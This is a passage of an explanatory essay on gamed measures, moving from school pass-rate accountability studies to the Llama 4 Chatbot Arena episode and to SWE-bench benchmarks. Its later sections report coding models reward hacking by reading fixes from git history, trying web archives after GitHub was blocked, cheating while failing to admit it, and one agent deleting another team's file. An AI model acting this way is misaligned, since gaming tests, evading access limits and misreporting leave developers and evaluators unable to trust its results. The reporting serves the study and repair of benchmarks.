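| 600 | 15.9% | 21.2% | +5.3 |

The children have learned the same amount in all four rows. The pass rate rises most when the pass mark is 500 because a bell curve is highest in the middle, so more pupils are just below the mark and a small improvement takes them over it. Two states with identical progress could therefore report pass-rate gains of one point and eight points.

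Pass marks distort gaps between groups even more. Say one group averages 550 and another 450, with the same spread of scores, and both improve by 50 points. The gap in average scores stays at 100 points, but the gap in pass rates falls from 24 percentage points to 14 if the pass mark is 400, and grows from 24 to 34 if it is 600. A state with the lower pass mark could announce that the gap is closing. Ho (2008), in *The Problem with "Proficiency"*, argued that pass rates give an unrepresentative picture of trends and gaps for this kind of reason. The comparison of racial gaps on the two Texas tests in the 1990s avoids the problem because it used average scores.

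When the spread of scores changes too, the pass rate can move in the opposite direction to the average. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, simulated two rounds of a test in which the average rose by 0.4 standard deviations and the scores moved closer together, as the law's supporters hoped. With the pass mark at 500, the pass rate rose from 63% to 84%. With the pass mark at 700, the rate stayed at 26%, and at 800 it fell from 5% to 2%.

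The same researchers then compared state tests with NAEP across the whole range of scores, so the comparison didn't depend on any pass mark. Between 2003 and 2007 the average gain was 0.21 standard deviations on the state tests and 0.09 on NAEP. Misleading pass rates therefore can't explain all of the difference between state and national results.

States can also make the pass mark easier to reach, by setting easier exams or lowering the standard for proficiency. In Texas, the share of pupils passing the eighth-grade maths exam rose from about 58% to 91% in six years. An analysis of the state's reading exams found that they became steadily easier between 1995 and 1998. Dee and Jacob estimated that states new to judging schools by results lowered their proficiency standards in fourth-grade maths between 2003 and 2007, by the equivalent of 8 to 10 points on NAEP. The estimate was too imprecise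 to rule out no change, but states that had judged schools this way before the law showed no such decline.

### Real gains under the same law

No Child Left Behind used pass rates, and many children probably learned more maths because of it. This is hard to show because the law applied everywhere at once. National scores might have risen anyway, for example because a national association of maths teachers had published new teaching standards in 2000.

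Dee and Jacob got round this by comparing two groups of states. About half the states already rated schools and threatened them with penalties before 2002, so the law changed little there. For each group, they measured how far NAEP scores moved from their earlier trend after the law. If the law worked, scores should have risen further above trend in the states where ratings and penalties were new. The comparison for fourth-grade maths covered 39 states.

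In the published version, Dee and Jacob (2011) estimated the gain in fourth-grade maths at 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, about the same as the effect of small classes in Tennessee. Gains in eighth-grade maths were smaller and mostly among low achievers. They found no evidence of a gain in fourth-grade reading.

Schools had little reason to drill for NAEP, so score inflation is unlikely to explain the maths result. Dee and Jacob also found no sign that changes in which pupils took the test, or in incomes and other conditions, had biased the estimate. Some earlier studies had found no effect, or even slower progress after 2002. Dee and Jacob replied that those studies either had no comparison group or stopped at 2005 and used a narrower definition of which states had been strict before.

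Fourth-graders near the bottom and near the top of the range gained on NAEP, which we wouldn't expect if schools were helping only the children in the middle. The Chicago results could still be right, because schools may have spent more time on maths with everybody and given extra help to pupils near the pass mark. Dee and Jacob measured the combined effect of tests, ratings and penalties, so we can't tell from their result whether a system without a pass mark would have done better.

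### Avoiding the worst rating and reaching for a better one

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) linked the records of 887,713 Texas pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999 to college records in the state and to earnings at about age 25. Teachers cannot coach a class for its future wages, so these outcomes work as a kind of audit test.

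Texas rated high schools mainly by the share of tenth-graders who passed TAAS. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed 25% of its pupils to pass each subject in 1995. This requirement rose by five points a year to 50% in 2000. The higher rating of "Recognized" required 70% in 1995 and 80% by 1998. White, Black, Hispanic and poor pupils each had to meet the standard as a group if they made up at least a tenth of the school. The weakest result decided the rating, and in over 90% of cases it was in maths.

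Because the required pass rate was rising, a school's risk of a bad rating could change from one year to the next. For example, a school that could expect 35% of its pupils to pass would have been fairly safe in 1996, when the requirement was 30%, but would have had about an even chance of a bad rating in 1997 and been almost certain to get one in 1998. Deming and colleagues predicted pass rates from pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores, then compared year groups within the same school that were at risk with those that were safe. They did the same for schools close to the Recognized line.

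The threat of the lowest rating raised the share of all pupils in the affected year groups who earned a bachelor's degree by about 0.4 percentage points. The gains were concentrated among pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade, the same pupils who lost out when a school was trying to earn the higher rating.

| Effect on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of Low-Performing | School close to Recognized |
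|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | No clear change |
| Maths courses completed, out of four | +0.07 | –0.11 |
| New to special education by tenth grade | –0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | –1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | –0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at about 25 | +$298 | –$748 |

Only 10% of these pupils normally went to a four-year college and about 5% got a degree, so changes of one or two percentage points are large for them. They earned about $14,000 a year at 25, so the gain is about 2% of their earnings and the loss about 5%.

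The special-education figures suggest why the two groups of schools had such different effects. At the time, special-education pupils could take TAAS, but their scores did not count towards the school's rating, and they could graduate without passing the test. In schools close to the Recognized line, weak pupils were more than twice as likely as usual to enter special education between eighth and tenth grade. They then took fewer maths courses. Somewhat more of them may have finished high school, but with special-education diplomas.

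Taking a few failing pupils out of the count raises the pass rate much more in some schools than in others. The typical school close to the Recognized line had 114 pupils in a year group, 84% of whom had passed eighth-grade maths. If the same share passes in tenth grade, 96 pupils pass and 18 fail, and taking six of the failing pupils out of the count raises the pass rate from 84% to 89%. The typical school at risk of the lowest rating had 212 pupils in a year group, only 56% of whom had passed. Taking out six failing pupils there raises the rate by less than two points. With more than 90 pupils failing, the school had little choice but to teach many of them more maths.

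Deming and colleagues call this taking the path of least resistance. Several of their other results fit this description. The gains were larger in big schools and in schools where more pupils had failed before, and the use of special education was greater where few had failed. When the researchers allowed for special-education status, the harm to weak pupils in the schools near Recognized disappeared. When they allowed for maths courses, the gains in degrees and earnings at the other schools almost disappeared. These last two checks are only suggestive, because children who enter special education or take more maths may differ in ways the records don't capture.

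The schools at each line also differed in wealth and race, so the easier route may not be the only reason for the different results. But the main comparison is between year groups in the same school, so lasting differences between schools can't explain the effects at either line. Some other schools would have been at risk because of one group of pupils, but that group was too small to count. The effects there were close to zero, as they should be if schools were responding to the rating.

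The study compares schools under more and less pressure within one system, so it can't show whether ratings made Texas pupils as a whole better off. It also doesn't show that TAAS scores were a good guide to learning. The maths exam was easy, at about eighth-grade level by national standards, but a tenth-grader who had failed maths in eighth grade probably needed to learn that material.

A pass mark does good when the easiest way to reach it is to teach the pupils who are behind, and harm when there is an easier way. Its effect depends on how many pupils have to improve, whether the rules let a school leave some of them out, and whether the material tested is worth learning. The same problem can arise with thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities, where the easiest course for a developer may be to test less thoroughly.

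### Counting progress instead

States can give schools credit for improvement anywhere on the scale. Education Next's *Let's Leave the Worst Parts of NCLB Behind* criticised pass rates for reducing each child's score to a 1 or a 0 and discarding the rest of the information. It added that the Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind (NCLB), lets states use other measures. Researchers at C-SAIL, an American centre for research on school standards, recommended an index with as many score categories as possible and more weight on pupils' growth than on their current achievement.

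Evidence from North Carolina gives some support for judging schools on pupils' growth. Ladd and Lauen (2009), in *Status versus Growth*, used ten years of pupil records to compare pressure to raise pass rates with pressure to raise growth. Pupils below the pass mark gained under both, and the researchers found little sign that schools ignored the weakest pupils under either. But only the pressure to raise pass rates lowered the reading scores of stronger pupils.

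Texas now counts progress as well. According to the Bush Center (2026), the better of a school's scores for achievement and progress makes up 70% of its rating, and the rest depends on narrowing the gaps between groups. A school needs 70 points out of 100 for an acceptable grade. After five unacceptable years in a row, the state must try to close the school or replace the district's elected board. A child who improves from 30 to 60 can now help the school, but a school that scores 69 in the fifth year faces a penalty that a school with 70 avoids. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the state's education commissioner, in taking over Fort Worth's schools, pointed to weak results across the whole district as well as at the schools that had triggered the takeover.

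Growth measures don't remove the temptation to choose whose results count. AI developers had a similar choice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard with no pass mark, where they could test many versions of a model in private.

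## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena: many private entries, one published score

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare AI models for free. It grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in 2023. It later became LMArena, and since January 2026 it has been called Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a question and gets side-by-side answers from two anonymous models chosen by the site. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting.

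The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports rankings. Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that faced stronger opponents, so the method gives each model a strength, π, and assumes that

chance that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

If A is three times as strong as B, it should win 75% of their battles. The published rating is a logarithm of this strength, on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their battles, and a model 10 points ahead about 51%.

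This design avoids two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. Voters can't favour a famous company, and nobody can leak the questions beforehand because visitors make them up. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the site's founders, already described the site as one of the most referenced leaderboards for language models, widely cited by the leading developers.

The top place brought publicity, and companies competed hard for it. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Taking part also gave companies a supply of questions from real users.

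### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of the larger one, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. That put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was an impressive result for an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

But people could not download the version that Meta sent to Arena. Meta disclosed in small print that this version was "optimized for conversationality", The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The independent researcher Simon Willison told The Verge that he regretted not reading the small print, and that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that received it.

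Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena promised to update its rules and add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could see what voters had liked. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer than other models', with more formatting and a lot of emoticons.

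LMArena's Style Control setting estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and adjusts the ratings for them. With it on, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, so length and formatting explain only part of its success. The rest could come from better answers or from things the adjustment doesn't cover, such as a friendlier tone.

The downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd on 12 April. That may understate how good it was, since score differences between many models were tiny, and a much older model, Qwen 2.5, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On an index of seven standard tests run by Artificial Analysis, the downloadable Maverick did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a test of understanding long stories, it scored only 28.1%, against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single rank could not have shown all of this, but anyone who chose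 Maverick because it was second on Arena was misinformed.

Meta said that it experiments with "all types of custom variants" and denied a rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. Later that month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was franker in Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for tests of this kind had "led us astray", because it hadn't produced the product people used most or liked best. Zuckerberg had a reason to play down a leaderboard on which his model now ranked about 35th, but he was also admitting, from Meta's own experience, that a company could raise its Arena rank without making its product better.

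Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the Financial Times as he left the company that the model's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

### The private entries

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Maverick was part of a wider problem. They combined records of 2 million Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models was appearing in few battles.

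Developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see how they scored, and decide which one to release. LMArena removed these private models from the data it published, so the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. They asked each anonymous model who had made it, and credited it to a company if its answers consistently named that company. By this method, they counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. They counted 10 from Google on the main leaderboard and found none from academic labs.

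Models can be wrong about who made them, so these numbers are approximate. LMArena knew the true numbers and didn't dispute the figure of 27 in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It did dispute that the testing was a secret privilege, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025, counting image models. Singh and colleagues had already addressed some of this by disclosing that Cohere had entered private variants only to measure how much they helped.

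Private entries also give developers more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the test prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% between them. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9%, not the 8.8% it said the researchers had claimed. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models, whose developers also publish things like the training code. Adding the open-weight models brings the researchers' total to nearly 39%.

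The data is useful because it gives developers a good idea of what Arena's visitors will ask next, much as a few old exams helped a Texas teacher predict the next one. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. Visitors also ask about some subjects much more than others. One set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

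To see how much this could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena battles (0%, 30% or 70%). They gave each copy 500 difficult questions from ArenaHard, a test LMArena had compiled from its visitors' prompts, and had GPT-4o judge the answers against those of a small Llama model. As an outside check, they also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

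| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study's often-quoted "112%" gain is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, not an increase in Arena rating. MMLU scores stayed about the same or fell slightly.

LMArena's main objection, a fair one, was that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show what human voters would do. Singh and colleagues noted that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with the human rankings, but that figure comes from comparing existing models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

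MMLU is also very different from Arena, and a model can get better at answering people's questions without learning more facts. The experiment shows that training can greatly raise ArenaHard scores without improving the academic knowledge that MMLU tests, but it doesn't show that the whole ArenaHard gain was score inflation. An audit test closer to the target, such as fresh questions from people who don't use Arena, would have been more informative.

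### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good. Each one's rating would have differed a little from its true value, because each had a limited number of battles and some would have drawn easier questions or more generous voters. The standard error measures the typical size of this random error. If Meta published only the highest rating, that rating would almost certainly be too high, because it would be too low only if all 27 errors were negative, and the chance of that is about 1 in 134 million.

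We can estimate how much too high the score is from the bell curve. A single rating lands more than 1.8 standard errors above the truth about once in 28 tries, so with 27 variants we should expect roughly one overestimate that large. The largest overestimate among the 27 is slightly higher on average, at 2.0 standard errors.

To convert this to points, we need the size of a standard error. In a table from April 2025 that Willison posted, a new Google model had a rating of 1392 after 3,325 votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1379 to 1402. That interval is 23 points wide, and a 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard errors, so one standard error is about 6 points.

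| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best rating, in standard errors | In points, if one standard error is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 |

LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which is close to the last row. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger and inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures come from a simulation, and LMArena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena's figure is the better estimate of the gain from luck alone.

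Singh and colleagues also tested this in practice by entering the same Cohere image model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That was correct, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained four places from the noise.

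Twelve points would have mattered near the top in April 2025, when four models with ratings between 1392 and 1407 tied for second place. But they could not have lifted Maverick from 32nd to second. A model rated 1392 was still joint second, so the model in 32nd place must have been well over 12 points below 1417.

Most of Maverick's advantage must therefore have come from a real difference between the versions, at least in how much voters liked them. Variants of a model usually differ, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better variant. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 8 points and the random error still has a standard deviation of 6. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10, so the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 20 points above the average variant. On average, about 13 of those points are a real advantage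 (20 × 64/100) and 7 are luck (20 × 36/100).

Once the model is public, the part of its rating that came from luck shrinks, because new votes aren't affected by which variant was lucky in private testing. If a model starts with 3,000 private votes and a 12-point excess, 3,000 public votes will cut the excess to about 6 points, and 27,000 will cut it to about 1. LMArena was right to say that this bias fades. The real advantage remains, because the chosen variant is better at getting votes.

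Whether that makes it a better model depends on what the leaderboard should measure. The Decoder reported LMArena's view that private testing is "a positive thing" if it helps developers suit millions of people's preferences. If the leaderboard should measure what Arena's visitors like, that's correct, and tuning a model to please them improves it. But Meta put the score in a sentence about Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio", and many readers took the ranking as a sign of general ability. For that purpose, longer answers and more emoticons inflate the score. Any merits the tuned version had were also no use to people who downloaded the other version.

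### The rules and rankings in 2026

Singh and colleagues' most important recommendation was that LMArena publish the score of every variant a company tests, with no way to withdraw it. They also suggested limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several variants in private, and Arena sends the results only to them.

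Under its September 2025 rules, LMArena also marks a rating as preliminary if it includes votes from before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for the luck if "enough" is a large number, but the rules don't specify one. When LMArena first proposed the idea, it had 2,000 new votes in mind, which would reduce the 12-point excess in the example above only to about 7.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a later rule that covers the case of the two Mavericks. A company can now have a model ranked shortly before its public release, but it must confirm in writing that the ranked and public versions are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena has also changed how it picks models for battles. In 2025, highly rated models were more likely to appear, which gave the leading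 companies more data. Now all public models typically have an equal chance, with some adjustments.

Companies still pay attention to the leaderboard. By the first week of July 2026 it had collected 7.15 million votes on 369 models, according to TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026), and the top ten were within about 30 points of each other. The Iranian agency Mehr News reported in *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026) that Arena also added a measure of factual accuracy in 2026, based on checking the claims in a model's answers rather than on voters' preferences.

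*AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese site IT之家, lists the rankings for 16 to 22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527, seven points ahead of another Google model, and Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1511. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. Carbon had 4,262 votes and a margin of error of ±10 points, so its standard error was about 5. If a company picked a model with that standard error from 27 equally good variants, and all its votes came from the private test, luck would add about 10 points to its score, more than Carbon's lead over second place. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but Arena's rules don't require companies to publish how many variants they tried, so readers can't rule it out.

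A developer can at best guess what Arena visitors will ask, but it can have both the questions and the answers for a fixed public benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real programming problems.

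## SWE-bench Verified: why OpenAI gave up a public coding benchmark

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each task is based on an issue, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a change. Each also has a known answer, because the project's maintainers had already accepted code that resolved the issue.

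One of them comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its login code searched the database for a user even when there was no username to search for. The fix was two extra lines that made the code stop if the username or password was missing. A model gets the issue and Django's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The grading program then runs unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether other code works. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others already pass on the old code and are run again to check that the model hasn't broken something else. The model never sees the tests, and it must pass all of them to get credit for the task.

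Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests were too specific. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI wanted the new set partly for safety decisions. According to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete programming tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its frontier safety framework.

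### From about 50% to 97%

The benchmark became the standard measure of coding ability, and companies reported their scores on it when they released new models. The Decoder described OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese makers of open-weight models as competing for small leads. In early 2025 the best models solved between 40% and 52% of the tasks, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. In the six months before February 2026 the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. By 1 September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, a DeepSeek model 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Vals AI, a company that tests models, then stopped running the benchmark on new ones because scores had so little room to improve.

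Some of the rise in scores came from changes in how the models were tested. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes how Epoch upgraded the tools, test environments and length limits it gives the models in February 2026. Scores improved significantly when it ran key models again, so the earlier low scores were partly due to a setup that didn't bring out what the models could do.

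### The audit

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, which affect scores in opposite directions.

OpenAI gave up the benchmark partly because of faulty tests. Its auditors took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faults are most likely in problems that a strong model struggled with. But the 82 problems are 16% of the full set, which is more than the 5–10% error rate Epoch had earlier estimated.

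Most of the faults made correct fixes fail. In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests checked for details that the task didn't require. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the issue, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered more than the issue asked for. One mathematical function had three separate bugs, which its maintainers fixed in a single change. The benchmark describes only one of the bugs to the model but tests for all three.

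Faults of this kind lower scores. If 82 problems are nearly impossible to solve from the issue and the code alone, a model that has only those should score at most about 84%.

The other reason was contamination, which raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1, a detail from Django's release notes.

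OpenAI then tested what models from three companies could reproduce from memory. It gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. Given the number of the Django login task and part of a sentence from the issue, GPT-5.2 wrote out the fix. That may have been partly a guess, because the sentence nearly gives the answer away. Claude, asked about another task, quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, which is harder to explain as a guess. Gemini reproduced details of an issue and its fix from little more than the task's number.

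These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each could reproduce. It also reported that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gave no figure. The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source ones, so OpenAI may have had a commercial interest in the result. Anyone can check the faulty tests, though, because they are public.

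OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, adopted it for its public dashboard because models were nearing the top of the old benchmark and the new one was harder, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

In eight months, the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited Pro as well, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers thought this was true of 9.4% of tasks, while an AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

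### Poolside's weekend

Poolside is a company that builds coding models. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe arriving at work one Monday to find that a version of its Laguna M.1 model, still in training, had gained 20% (presumably percentage points) on SWE-bench Pro over the weekend. Its score of about 64% put it in first place, ahead of much bigger models. The team was suspicious because the model's results on other benchmarks, which in effect served as audit tests, had not jumped.

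The cause was git, which programmers use to record every change to a project. For each task, the model gets a copy of a project set back to a point before the fix. But the copies still contained the record of later changes, so a model could find the fix by searching. Laguna searched the record for words connected with its task, found the accepted fix and read it.

After the engineers deleted the later history, they found that the model also tried to download projects from GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, it tried web archives and the sites that distribute finished software packages. Not all of these attempts worked. Poolside saw similar behaviour in other companies' models.

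Cutting off the internet would stop this, but many tasks need downloads, and looking things up is part of a programmer's job. In one task on a different benchmark, which involved a program for drawing realistic images, the model found a well-known similar program on its author's website and learned from it. Adams and colleagues didn't think they could simply call that cheating. They also tried telling the model not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history, which reduced the copying in early tests but didn't end it.

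Laguna's jump was reward hacking, whereas GPT-5.2's knowledge of Django was contamination. Both models had an answer that somebody else had written, but the two problems need different repairs. Deleting the project's history stops a model from looking up a fix there, but not from remembering one from training. Using only bugs fixed after the model's training prevents it from remembering the fixes, but it can still look them up if it has internet access. An evaluator can also read the commands a model used to look up a fix, whereas a model that remembers one may simply write it down.

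### How often models look up the answer

In December 2025, CAISI, the centre for AI standards at the US agency NIST, published an analysis of cheating in its tests of AI agents. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. Across 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 cheated successfully twice by looking up newer code, and o4-mini did so five times with code that passed the tests but wasn't a proper fix. CAISI used an AI tool to search the records and warned that it could have missed cases. NIST added that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

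A few months later, looking up answers was no longer rare, at least on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the projects' history, blocked nearly all internet access and reran the benchmark, Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

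Claude copied the answers in 63% of its successes, which account for about 55 points of its score, but it lost only 14 points without access to the answers. So it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those problems by itself, and copied because that was easier. How often a model cheats is therefore a poor guide to how inflated its score is. The estimate is rough, because Claude could still remember some fixes from training, and blocking the internet may also have removed some legitimate help.

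Jain's results for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, measure score inflation more directly, because Cursor ran three successive Claude models both ways.

| Model, at its highest effort setting | With history and internet | Sealed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

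Between the oldest and newest of these models, the ordinary score rose by 14.8 points and the sealed score by 6.0. On this evidence, about 60% of the improvement came from getting better at finding the answers. OpenAI's models had smaller differences, of one to four points, so the figure for Claude doesn't apply to every developer.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, went further and tried to get the highest score they could without solving any tasks. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that they audited eight widely used agent benchmarks and built programs that exploited weaknesses in the grading. The programs scored 100% or close to it on six benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game*, extended the work to ten benchmarks with an automated tool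 and got near-perfect scores on nine. A common weakness was that the agent and the grader shared a computer environment, so the agent could interfere with its own grading.

The Berkeley team deliberately searched for loopholes, so its results are weak evidence of how much loopholes raise ordinary models' scores. The work is more useful for fixing benchmarks. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, Wang and colleagues alternated between finding flaws with the same tool and patching them, and the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly all to under 10%.

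### Do newer models cheat less?

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder gave the rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

The newest models from the same two companies did better in a test that the security company Gray Swan published on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took shortcuts of this kind in 0.8% of cases. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*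 lists 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The improvement is large but limited to some developers. The AISI and Gray Swan rates come from different tasks, so they don't show how much any one company's models have improved. Gray Swan didn't rerun SWE-bench, so a low rate in its scenarios is only indirect evidence that a model would leave a project's history alone. Now that the results are public, developers have a reason to train for this test.

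### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even a model that solves every task honestly might write code that a project's maintainers would reject. METR asked four maintainers of three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written. After the same adjustment, the models' average score was about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

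The gap alone isn't score inflation, since the maintainers were stricter than the tests. But METR estimated that the test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' marks. The oldest model, an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed the tests on 30 of the study's 95 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, a rise of about 35 points in 15 months. The 9.6-point yearly excess adds up to 12 points over that time, or about a third of the rise. The estimate is uncertain, though, and the true share could be anywhere from nothing to about three-quarters. When METR kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference between the two rates of increase was no longer statistically significant.

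METR also warned against treating the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again.

Cognition, which makes coding agents, has built a benchmark called FrontierCode around the maintainer's question. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported 81% fewer false positives (bad changes that pass) than on SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that grading combines hidden tests with a checklist written by maintainers, which covers things such as style and project conventions.

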